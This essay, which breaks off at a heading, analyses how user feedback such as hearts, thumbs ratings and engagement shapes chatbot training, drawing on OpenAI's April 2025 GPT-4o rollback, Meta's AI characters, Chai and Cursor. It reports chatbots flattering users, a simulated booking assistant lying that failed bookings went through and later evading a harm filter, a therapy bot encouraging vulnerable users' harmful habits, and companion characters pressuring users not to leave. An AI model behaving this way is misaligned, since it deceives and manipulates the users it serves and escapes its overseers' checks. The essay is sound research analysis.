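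Han and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF teaches a system to satisfy annotators who follow researchers' guidelines. Users, whom the assistant is supposed to serve, have their own goals. The criticism is fair, since an annotator reading a stranger's complaint about a bad day may reward a list of advice when the stranger would have preferred kindness. Meta learned from the hearts that a warmer tone pleases some users, which written guidelines could easily have left out.

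But users can express their preferences only about what the interface lets them rate. A heart mostly records that a message felt good, often at the end of a conversation. Han and colleagues found that their classifier was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and expected it to help only with tone or style. They also call hearts "a solid proxy for user satisfaction", but their evidence better supports the narrower claim about tone or style. A correct answer to a dull question may get no heart even if it was exactly what the user needed.

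The helpfulness score comes from a model of annotators' preferences, so someone who trusts users' feedback over annotators' judgment could reasonably dismiss a fall in the score that reflects small differences in tone, but that doesn't excuse saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello. Whether users as a whole were better off is still unknown, because a gain in hearts is weak evidence about the people who never give them. Better evidence would be how many users in each group came back or had to ask again.

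Simulations suggest that stronger training on user approval could do more harm than a few misplaced farewells. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on feedback from simulated users. As a booking assistant, it learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through, because users couldn't see the error and reacted badly to hearing about it. As a therapist, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so. It did this even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, while treating the others properly.

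The simulated users were designed to reward bad replies, so these results don't show how often real users would. Han and colleagues report nothing similar. But their largest gains in hearts came partly from relationship support and companionship, where users can easily approve of replies that aren't in their interest, and a test with hostile prompts isn't designed to catch such replies. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety data into training improved the models' safety scores but barely reduced the manipulation.

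Adding a safety reward therefore does not guarantee that a user reward is harmless. Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, later judged such signals unsuitable as a direct reward, partly because the signals reproduced the flattery that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

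## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

OpenAI had found this flattery in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Soon after the update's release, users complained that the chatbot praised them excessively. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

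More seriously, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company withdrew it within days and named a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of several likely causes.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April they changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, which softened the behaviour without retraining. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each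 week.

### What OpenAI says went wrong

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the chatbot's memory of its users and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably added to the increase in sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

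A little arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless can add up. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, ideal training changes the odds of a flattering answer like this:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(gap / λ)

The gap is the flattering answer's reward minus the honest answer's, and λ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose the starting model flatters in 20% of its answers, λ is 0.05, and the main reward scores honest answers 0.1 points higher. Training then cuts flattery to 3%. Suppose a developer then makes three changes, each of which moves the gap 0.07 points towards flattery. Any one change alone leaves honest answers slightly ahead and flattery at 12%, still below the original 20%. All three together put flattering answers 0.11 points ahead, and flattery rises to 69%.

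Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because the company hasn't published an ablation, an experiment that leaves out one change at a time to measure its effect. In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's blunter account, OpenAI's teams found that they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

The new reward may not fully explain the flattery, for two reasons. OpenAI wrote in its first post that it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, and it hasn't explained how the "additional" reward differed from that earlier use. The version it restored was also too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was one of them. They also found nearly 50 cases of people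 who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. The withdrawn update was available for less than a week, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases.

### Why the checks missed it

The update's results on OpenAI's fixed tests of mathematics, coding and chat looked good. OpenAI's safety tests focused on malicious users, with some coverage of topics such as suicide and health. None of the tests it ran before a release measured sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

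The company then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. The version, known internally as HH, did best of several candidates. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

An A/B test reliably shows which version users like more, but OpenAI had just trained the model partly on what users liked. If users overrate flattery, both the reward and the test will score it too highly. Return rates favoured the same version as the test, although they seem like a more independent check because returning takes more effort than a click and comes later.

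It is less clear why so many people objected within days to a version that test users had liked. The complaints came from the most vocal users, and average approval can rise even when a minority strongly dislikes a change. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A compliment may please someone at first but become annoying with repetition, or lose its value when they see other people posting the same one. OpenAI hasn't published the A/B results, so these explanations are guesses.

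OpenAI says that some of its testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. Employees were more specific, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. Either way, managers chose good numbers from users over a few experts' impressions, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

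### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

OpenAI's explanation depends on the claim that users reward flattery. The best controlled evidence for this comes from "Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*.

Researchers first measured how often 11 widely used models took the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

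The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. One also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were when the reply took the participant's side.

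| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

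People gave better ratings to the advice that left them more certain of themselves and less willing to apologise. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling them that an AI had written the reply changed these effects on their judgment. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", so a developer couldn't solve the problem by asking users to rate fairness instead of quality.

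The difference in quality ratings is modest. In the live chat, the margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random person from the sycophantic group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time. But training can greatly amplify a modest preference. In the Bradley–Terry model, 59% corresponds to a reward lead of 0.36 points. With the same starting point and penalty as before, and no opposing reward, that lead would raise flattery from 20% of answers to more than 99%, although real training usually stops well short of this theoretical optimum.

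In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as support. The results therefore don't show that users would prefer flattery to a tactful answer that covered both sides. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so the disapproving model must sometimes have been unfair. Participants only said that they would return, though the employees' account of the HH test suggests that real users do.

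### From biased ratings to a sycophantic model

Training on people's preferences can make a model more sycophantic on some questions but not others. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that light training increases agreement with users' false beliefs if the reward model, on average, scores answers that agree with the user above answers that correct them. Strong training can be less predictable, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores may dominate.

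To see how often this happens, they added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they had a model write 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others. A test that averages over all questions could therefore show little change while the model gets worse on about a third of them.

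These reward models learned from comparisons, not from thumbs ratings in a live product. Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings are more biased when the person who wrote the question also judges the answer. A hired rater may well recognize a mistaken claim in someone else's question, but the person who wrote it believes the claim and will tend to see a correct answer as wrong. Users who tap a thumb are nearly always judging answers to their own questions. The researchers haven't tested this conjecture. If they are right, adding thumbs ratings to a reward that already includes paid raters' judgments would push it towards favoring agreement with the user, which fits OpenAI's account.

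### Flattery for some users or for everyone

Williams and colleagues ran their experiments with simulated users half a year before the April update. They used KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples without needing two answers to the same question. In each round, simulated users talked to the latest model, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

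The researchers' therapy chatbot targeted vulnerable users even when they were only 2% of the total. Out of 100 users, a model that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98, while one that encourages everyone's harmful habits pleases only two. A model that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100 by encouraging harmful habits only in the vulnerable users. This manipulative model would therefore win an A/B test against the model that gives everyone sound advice, by 100 satisfied users to 98.

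Hired raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about them, while users reveal a lot about themselves in the conversations they rate.

Williams and colleagues also tried using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the booking assistant learned to evade the filter. It stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

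Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users quickly became more sycophantic than the models they were talking to, while real users stayed less sycophantic than the models. They used a different simulation, but their result is a reason not to estimate real-world rates from simulated ratings.

Later experiments have reproduced the targeting under some conditions. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) adapted three of the original settings and found that safety training could reduce or worsen harmful behaviour, depending on the setting's design. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) trained models to satisfy a mixture of users. Models that could see what kind of user they were talking to learned to target some users, while models that couldn't became more willing to endorse everyone. The latter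 could still distinguish users who were at fault from users who weren't, but they set a lower standard for both, even with users who had explicitly asked for the opposite.

The April update looks more like this second pattern, since the praise reached many people who disliked it. A chatbot that remembers its users has more information about each of them, and might move towards targeting its praise. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

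### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testers' impressions more weight and to consider letting volunteers try updates early. Being able to block a release over behaviour matters most for the problem with A/B tests, because it allows evidence other than users' ratings to overrule those ratings.

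OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it didn't explain how it would measure this or promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its next major release, GPT-5, included a router that selects which model answers each message. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company trains the router continuously on users' reactions, such as when they switch models and which answers they prefer, as well as on measured correctness.

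For GPT-5, OpenAI also scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as part of the reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with GPT-4o. The comparison is with the latest GPT-4o at the time, not with the withdrawn update.

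Shapira and colleagues' theory supports this general approach. They show that the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy is a penalty on agreement with false beliefs:

corrected reward = original reward − penalty × agreement with a false belief

In the earlier example, where flattering answers led by 0.11 points, a penalty of 0.11 would reduce flattery from 69% to 20%, the starting model's rate. Reducing it further would require a larger penalty. The correction also depends on software that can tell agreement from tactful neutrality, and a model trained against that software may learn to exploit its mistakes.

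OpenAI's figures warrant some caution because the company trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score and then reported that it did well on sycophancy evaluations. If the same kind of grader did both jobs, any flattery it failed to recognise would go unpenalised in training and undetected in the evaluations, much as users' approval skewed both the reward and the A/B test in April. A separate panel of people judging the same answers would be a stronger check.

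The figures also come from OpenAI's own test of models from August 2025, so they are weak evidence of how sycophantic the chatbots of 2026 are. The pressure behind the problem hasn't gone away. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

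### Whether to keep the thumbs

A developer that ignored users' ratings would lose useful information. OpenAI defended the ratings by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. There is also good evidence that users notice faults AI models miss.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) studied 1,000 cases in which people had typed a complaint to a chatbot. They left out complaints about personal taste, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. A language model then tried to improve the criticised answer, with or without seeing the complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

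Another AI model judged whether each problem was fixed, but its judgments on these real complaints agreed only weakly with a human check. Agreement was much stronger on errors that the researchers had planted in good answers. For these planted errors, feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%.

These results also count against replacing users with AI judges, an approach that Shapira and colleagues think their own findings support. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the real complaints where only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem. An AI judge that compared the two revisions chose the fixed one 34% of the time when the large model had written them, and 54% when the small model had. AI judges may favor flattery less than users do, but they seem to miss some of the same faults as the models they judge.

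Unlike a typed complaint, a thumbs-down does not show what was wrong with a response. Thumbs ratings may also become less useful as chatbots improve. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or decisions made up a growing share of Claude's thumbs data between late 2024 and late 2025. One possible reason they give is that better models make fewer basic mistakes for users to report. If so, the ratings would become a poorer guide to faults while a larger share of them came from conversations where users' approval is least reliable.

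The effect of a rating depends largely on how the developer uses it. Suppose a chatbot truthfully reports that a booking has failed, and the user responds with a thumbs-down. The rating reflects a real problem, and an engineer who reads the conversation can repair the booking tool. But if the rating goes straight into the reward, training makes the truthful report less likely, as happened with Williams and colleagues' booking assistant.

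## Meta's social characters and the demotion of user signals

Developers can also use people's reactions to help choose training examples, without making the reactions a reward. The team behind Meta's AI characters settled on this after trying several user signals. Its product, AI Studio, lets people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger create a character with a name, traits and instructions, then chat with it or share it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie et al.) describes 15 versions of the language model behind these characters, all built on Llama 3.1. The team tested seven before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed eight between August 2024 and March 2025.

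Most of the reward came from trained raters' opinions about which replies were engaging, rather than from users' own behaviour, even though the team wanted people to use the characters more.

### Chai's reward for another message

Chai Research had earlier trained reward models directly on the behaviour of people using its app, where they chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the work.

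One reward model predicted whether the user would keep talking. In its training data, the last reply or last few replies of each conversation counted as failures, and all the earlier ones as successes. Another predicted whether the user would press the button that asks for a different reply. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score. The chatbot didn't learn from the scores.

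Chai compared these reward models with no reward model in a 30-day A/B test on new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10% of new users would normally be active on day 30, the combined model would raise this to 13%. Choosing replies that people didn't reject improved retention twice as much as choosing replies that kept them talking, although it barely lengthened conversations. Conversation length is therefore a poor guide even to whether someone will come back.

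Star ratings helped less. The app asked for them on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. Predicting four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which could be chance, while predicting three or more lengthened them by 9.8%. The details may be unreliable, since the published paper still has placeholders such as "X%" where results should be.

Chai's labels have the opposite fault to the heart reactions in Meta's assistant, which favoured goodbyes. A satisfied user's goodbye counts against Chai's last reply, and anything that delays the goodbye counts as a success. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes replies that this could encourage. The study collected 1,200 replies from companion-app characters to simulated users who said goodbye. Some characters ignored the goodbye or pressed the user with questions, and others implied that they would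 be hurt if the user left. The study doesn't show that the apps learned this from engagement data, but a reward for continued chats would favour such replies whenever they kept the user talking.

### What Meta counted as engagement

Meta ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version and compared two measures between the groups:

breadth = average share of days on which a user engaged, counting everyone in the group

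depth = total engagement in the group / number of users who engaged at all

Nie and colleagues don't define the actions that count, though an appendix mentions daily participation and total "sends", presumably messages.

Suppose a group has four users. In one week, one sends 200 messages over seven days, another sends 30 over two days, a third sends 10 on one day, and the fourth never opens the app. Breadth is 10 active days out of 28, or 36%. Depth is 240 messages divided by three active users, or 80. If the heaviest user doubles to 400 messages, depth rises by 83% although nobody else has changed. If instead the person who sent 10 messages stops using the app, depth also rises, to 115, because that person no longer counts in the average. The loss does show up in breadth, which falls to 32%.

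Neither measure shows whether the heaviest users are having fun or can't stop using the product. Nie and colleagues describe it as centred on entertainment, social connection and well-being, but report no measure of users' well-being. Someone who makes up with a friend after one chat with the character and goes to see the friend adds less to both measures than someone who stays at home and talks to the character every night.

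### Raters for the reward, users for the examples

These measures describe a group of people over a week, but training requires a score for each reply, so Meta's team had to predict which replies would raise engagement.

Raters saw a character's description and the conversation so far, then chose the more engaging of two replies. Some judged the latest reply in recorded conversations, and others chatted with the character themselves and judged every turn. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote bad replies. The team discarded pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to score replies higher just for being long or having many emojis. The team then fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the choices and used its scores for reinforcement learning.

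Raters can answer several questions about a reply, which a reaction button doesn't allow. They marked replies that violated a character's description, and the share of such replies fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to the raters' labels and corrections.

The team's three-rater experiment had shown that one label per pair was enough for training, but the labels went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on data up to late September 2024 agreed with raters on 72.5% of the latest comparisons of recorded chats, but on only 57.2% of the next batch, from October. Adding the October data to the training set raised the figure to 72.1%. The model could still learn what raters found engaging, but the developer had to keep collecting new judgments.

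Separate classifiers, most of them much smaller, predicted what users would do after a reply. The team tried five signals: sending another message within ten minutes, reacting with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and writing feedback. In the end it used only the predictions of another message and of a thumbs-up, and only to help pick training examples. The software kept the best of several candidate replies to each user's message if its score was high enough.

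Selection of this kind limits how much damage a bad signal can do in one round. Suppose 1% of a character's replies are flattering goodbyes, and a faulty signal always ranks those first. If the developer generates eight replies per message and picks the best by this signal alone, about 8% of the chosen examples will be flattering goodbyes. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can keep making these replies more likely. The damage from selection grows if the developer repeats it. If the next version produces flattering goodbyes at that 8% rate, a second round raises their share of the examples to about 47%. In Meta's system the signals only supplemented other scores, which should weaken the effect further.

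### Four biases in what users press

Users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it. For example, a user might ask a travel-guide character to plan a weekend, leave its question about the budget unrated, and then give the itinerary a thumbs-up. The classifier learns to score the itinerary above the question, even though the question may have made the itinerary better. Nie and colleagues found that their thumbs-up model favoured wordy replies over clarifying questions.

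Like hearts, thumbs-up tended to come at the end of a conversation, among phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night", so the classifier rewards pleasantries and flattery.

The balance of positive and negative labels also varied with the type of conversation, for instance between romantic role-play and requests for pictures. Suppose people like 2% of replies in romantic role-play and 0.5% of replies to picture requests, and the two types are equally common. A classifier that detects romance but not the quality of a reply will rank a liked reply above an unliked one 65% of the time, counting ties as half. It looks moderately accurate, but it can't choose between two replies to the same message unless one of them changes the type of conversation, and then it might reward a character for answering a picture request with flirtation.

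Finally, the classifiers relied too heavily on earlier turns, and the heart classifier was at risk of the same problem. Someone delighted by a joke may give a thumbs-up to the dull reply that follows.

Nie and colleagues give no rates for any of these biases, so it is hard to tell which matters most. The two signals they kept are biased in opposite directions, since thumbs-up favour friendly endings to a chat and continued chats favour delaying the ending. Using both may cancel some of the bias, but the team said it kept them because they performed most consistently.

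The raters' reward model had a related weakness, because its scores weren't comparable between conversations. The team first looked for difficult messages by picking those whose replies had the lowest average scores. But long conversations got lower scores regardless of quality, and the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic chats. The team then switched to picking messages whose candidate replies differed most in score.

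### What went wrong with version 12

Before each release, the team calculated a win rate, which is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's for the same message. It did this on messages from real users and on "internal" messages from staff and contractors. The table shows these win rates with the results of the A/B tests that followed.

| Version | Win rate, user messages | Win rate, internal messages | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
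|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12, from November 2024, had the highest win rate on user messages and was the only version to reduce depth. On internal messages, the reward model scored it below the version it was meant to replace. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had fitted the model too closely to the user conversations used to train the reward model, and pushed it towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably.

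A very high win rate is suspicious because real improvements from one version to the next are small. Before launch, human judges preferred each new version to its predecessor in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the win rates based on the reward model's scores were 53.6% to 57.6%. Some exaggeration is normal, since each version is trained on those scores. But when the win rate suddenly reaches 70.7%, the new version is more likely to be doing something the reward model overrates than to have become much more popular with people. A win rate also ignores the size of each win, so a habit that slightly raises the score of nearly every reply can produce a very high one.

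After version 12, the team set a limit of 65% for the win rate, with 60% as the ideal. It also began treating a large difference between the user and internal figures as a warning.

The evidence for the 65% limit is poor. Versions 11 and 14 also exceeded it on user messages, and they had the two largest gains in breadth. Apart from version 12, a higher win rate on user messages usually went with a larger gain. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but they report 68.1% for version 14. The difference between the two win rates separates version 12, the one failure, from the successes much better. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But a rule based on this difference may not catch the next failure, because it is drawn from only one.

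Even that failure is a little uncertain. The margin of error for version 12's change in depth runs from −5.6% to −0.2%, so it almost reaches zero, and about one of the table's 16 results would be expected to look significant by chance alone. The margins are more trustworthy than those in the heart study because the calculation treats each user, rather than each message, as one observation.

Nie and colleagues cite version 12 as a reason for keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning. They don't say which rewards they used to train it, so its failure is weak evidence against those signals in particular. In a small study, scores from the models that predicted continued chats and thumbs-up rose from version 7 to version 12, much like those from the raters' reward model, so they apparently wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

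Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, but their detailed results show that only six did. Four of those six had gains on both measures that were clearly larger than chance. Some of the gains came from pictures rather than better replies. Letting characters draw pictures on request added 1.7% to breadth in version 9, about as much as the version's whole gain. In version 10, characters began sending pictures without being asked, and Nie and colleagues call this the main reason for that version's increase.

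Still, gains of 18% and 19% in depth are too large to dismiss as chance. Part of the method's success came from using recent conversations. In a separate A/B test, a model trained on messages from chats with the latest version had 10.6% more depth than one trained on older chats.

### Emojis the reward model never saw

The team discovered a drawback of fresh conversations when it tried to reduce the number of emojis. Raters might have preferred cheerful replies, which might have taught the reward model to favor emojis. The team therefore removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so a reply got the same score with or without them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 after 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

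Nie and colleagues attribute the model's emoji use to the conversations used in training. A language model tends to continue in the style of the preceding text, and the earlier turns were full of emojis. Those turns include replies from recent versions of the same model, so a habit can pass from one version to the next through the chat logs, even if no rater rewards it.

The experiment shows that training can increase a feature even when that feature is hidden from the reward model. It doesn't fully establish the cause, because the reward model still scored the words. If it gave excited wording higher scores, and the model being trained usually adds emojis to excited wording, the emojis would increase along with the excitement. Removing emojis from the earlier turns as well would have helped separate the two explanations.

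The team started cleaning the conversations. The characters overused certain phrases, with "OMG" in about 4% of replies and "LOL" and "mind blown" in about 3% each. The team used software to remove such phrases from the training examples and earlier turns, and to repair broken formatting. This cut repetitive phrases in live chats by 60% without collecting any new ratings.

Emojis may have played a part in version 12 too, but the evidence conflicts. Nie and colleagues write that version 12 used emojis aggressively, but their results table shows emojis in 16.7% of its replies, down from 20.2% in version 10.

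### Whether engagement is worth training for

Irvine and colleagues argue that a chatbot made for entertainment should be judged by whether people enjoy it enough to keep talking and come back. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) extends this view to emotional support, on the grounds that a person who isn't engaged is unlikely to feel better. The paper ties engagement to the user's reaction to the conversation's purpose, a stricter test than counting messages.

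Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a broader defence in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "People are smart," he said. "They know what's valuable in their lives." He added that when a designer thinks a habit is bad and the user finds it valuable, the user is usually right. He also said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15. In *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends*, 404 Media reported that it couldn't find a source for those numbers, and that AI Studio hosted "therapist" characters that falsely claimed to have licences. Users can't judge how valuable a character is to them if they are misled about its qualifications.

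Users of AI companions often report benefits. In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), most participants thought that their romantic relationships with AI had been good for them. One said the companion's encouragement had helped her take her medication regularly. Another said his companion had helped him manage stress so well that he stopped his medication and therapy. He considered this a success and may have been right, but a developer could not determine that from his opinion or his message count.

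Patel objected that people who spend hours on TikTok might not say they are happy with the time they spend there. People can want to continue something without being glad afterwards that they did, and the best evidence that this happens with chatbots comes from a randomised trial. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the inner workings of a Llama 3.1 model, the same family that Meta's characters use, so that it encouraged a relationship with the user more or less strongly.

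In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. But the gap in attachment widened over the month. People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average. They didn't find these versions more helpful, and Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health from four weeks of conversations with any version.

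A seven-day test like Meta's would record most of the early appeal and miss much of the decline. If attachment brings people back, their return would also register as success. However, the trial didn't show that the conversations damaged people's health, and researchers had assigned its participants to talk to an AI. People who seek out a companion may gain or lose more from one.

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that engagement targets reward more interaction even when less would be better for the user. It calls for companies to offer an optional mode that aims at later outcomes, such as less regret or progress towards the user's own goals. Users would choose how much the chatbot challenges them and could overrule it. This answers Zuckerberg's worry about designers who think they know best, but people who are strongly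 attached to a flattering character may be the least likely to switch the mode on.

Meta has been less willing to rely on users' own judgment when they are children. In January 2026 it paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it developed a version limited to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). The pause came a week before Meta was due to stand trial over harms to children, according to AJC's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026). Teenagers kept access to the ordinary assistant.

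Later outcomes are too slow and scarce to score individual replies, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, but a developer could still use them to decide on a release. Kirk and colleagues' trial detected differences of a few points with about 2,000 people, whereas Meta typically gives each version in an A/B test a tenth of its traffic. Meta could ask a sample of those users a month later whether they were glad of the time they had spent, which would cost little compared with training the model.

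## A code editor trained on what programmers accept

Meta's raters had to say which reply they found more engaging. Cursor, an AI code editor, instead learns from what programmers do as they work. They accept a suggested line because they want it in their program, or they keep typing. A bad line can waste an afternoon, so accepting a suggestion looks like a more serious judgment than tapping a heart.

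Cursor trains two systems this way. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests. Cursor measured the reported results for both systems itself and published them without sample sizes or margins of error. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, and the editor was renamed Grok Build in November 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

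### When a suggestion is worth showing

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor. If it is confident enough about the next edit, it displays a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reported more than 400 million requests a day.

Programmers turn down most suggestions of this kind. JetBrains, which makes competing editors, reports an acceptance rate of about 30% in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), close to GitHub Copilot's 27.5% in 2022. Tab has to learn when to show nothing, because unwanted suggestions are distracting and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't predict what the programmer will do next.

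Copilot used a filter for this in 2022. A small statistical model scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor built the decision into Tab's reward instead. In the simplified version that the company published, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, then:

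expected reward for showing = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance gets an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance gets −0.15. The two reward values set the threshold, so with rewards of 0.9 and −0.1, Tab would show anything with more than a 10% chance. If the reward were 1 for an acceptance and 0 for everything else, showing a suggestion would never be worse than showing nothing, and users would get one at every keystroke.

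Tab's real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the option to jump to another place in the code. Size matters because a closing bracket is much easier to get accepted than a ten-line function, but saves much less work.

### Why old clicks mislead

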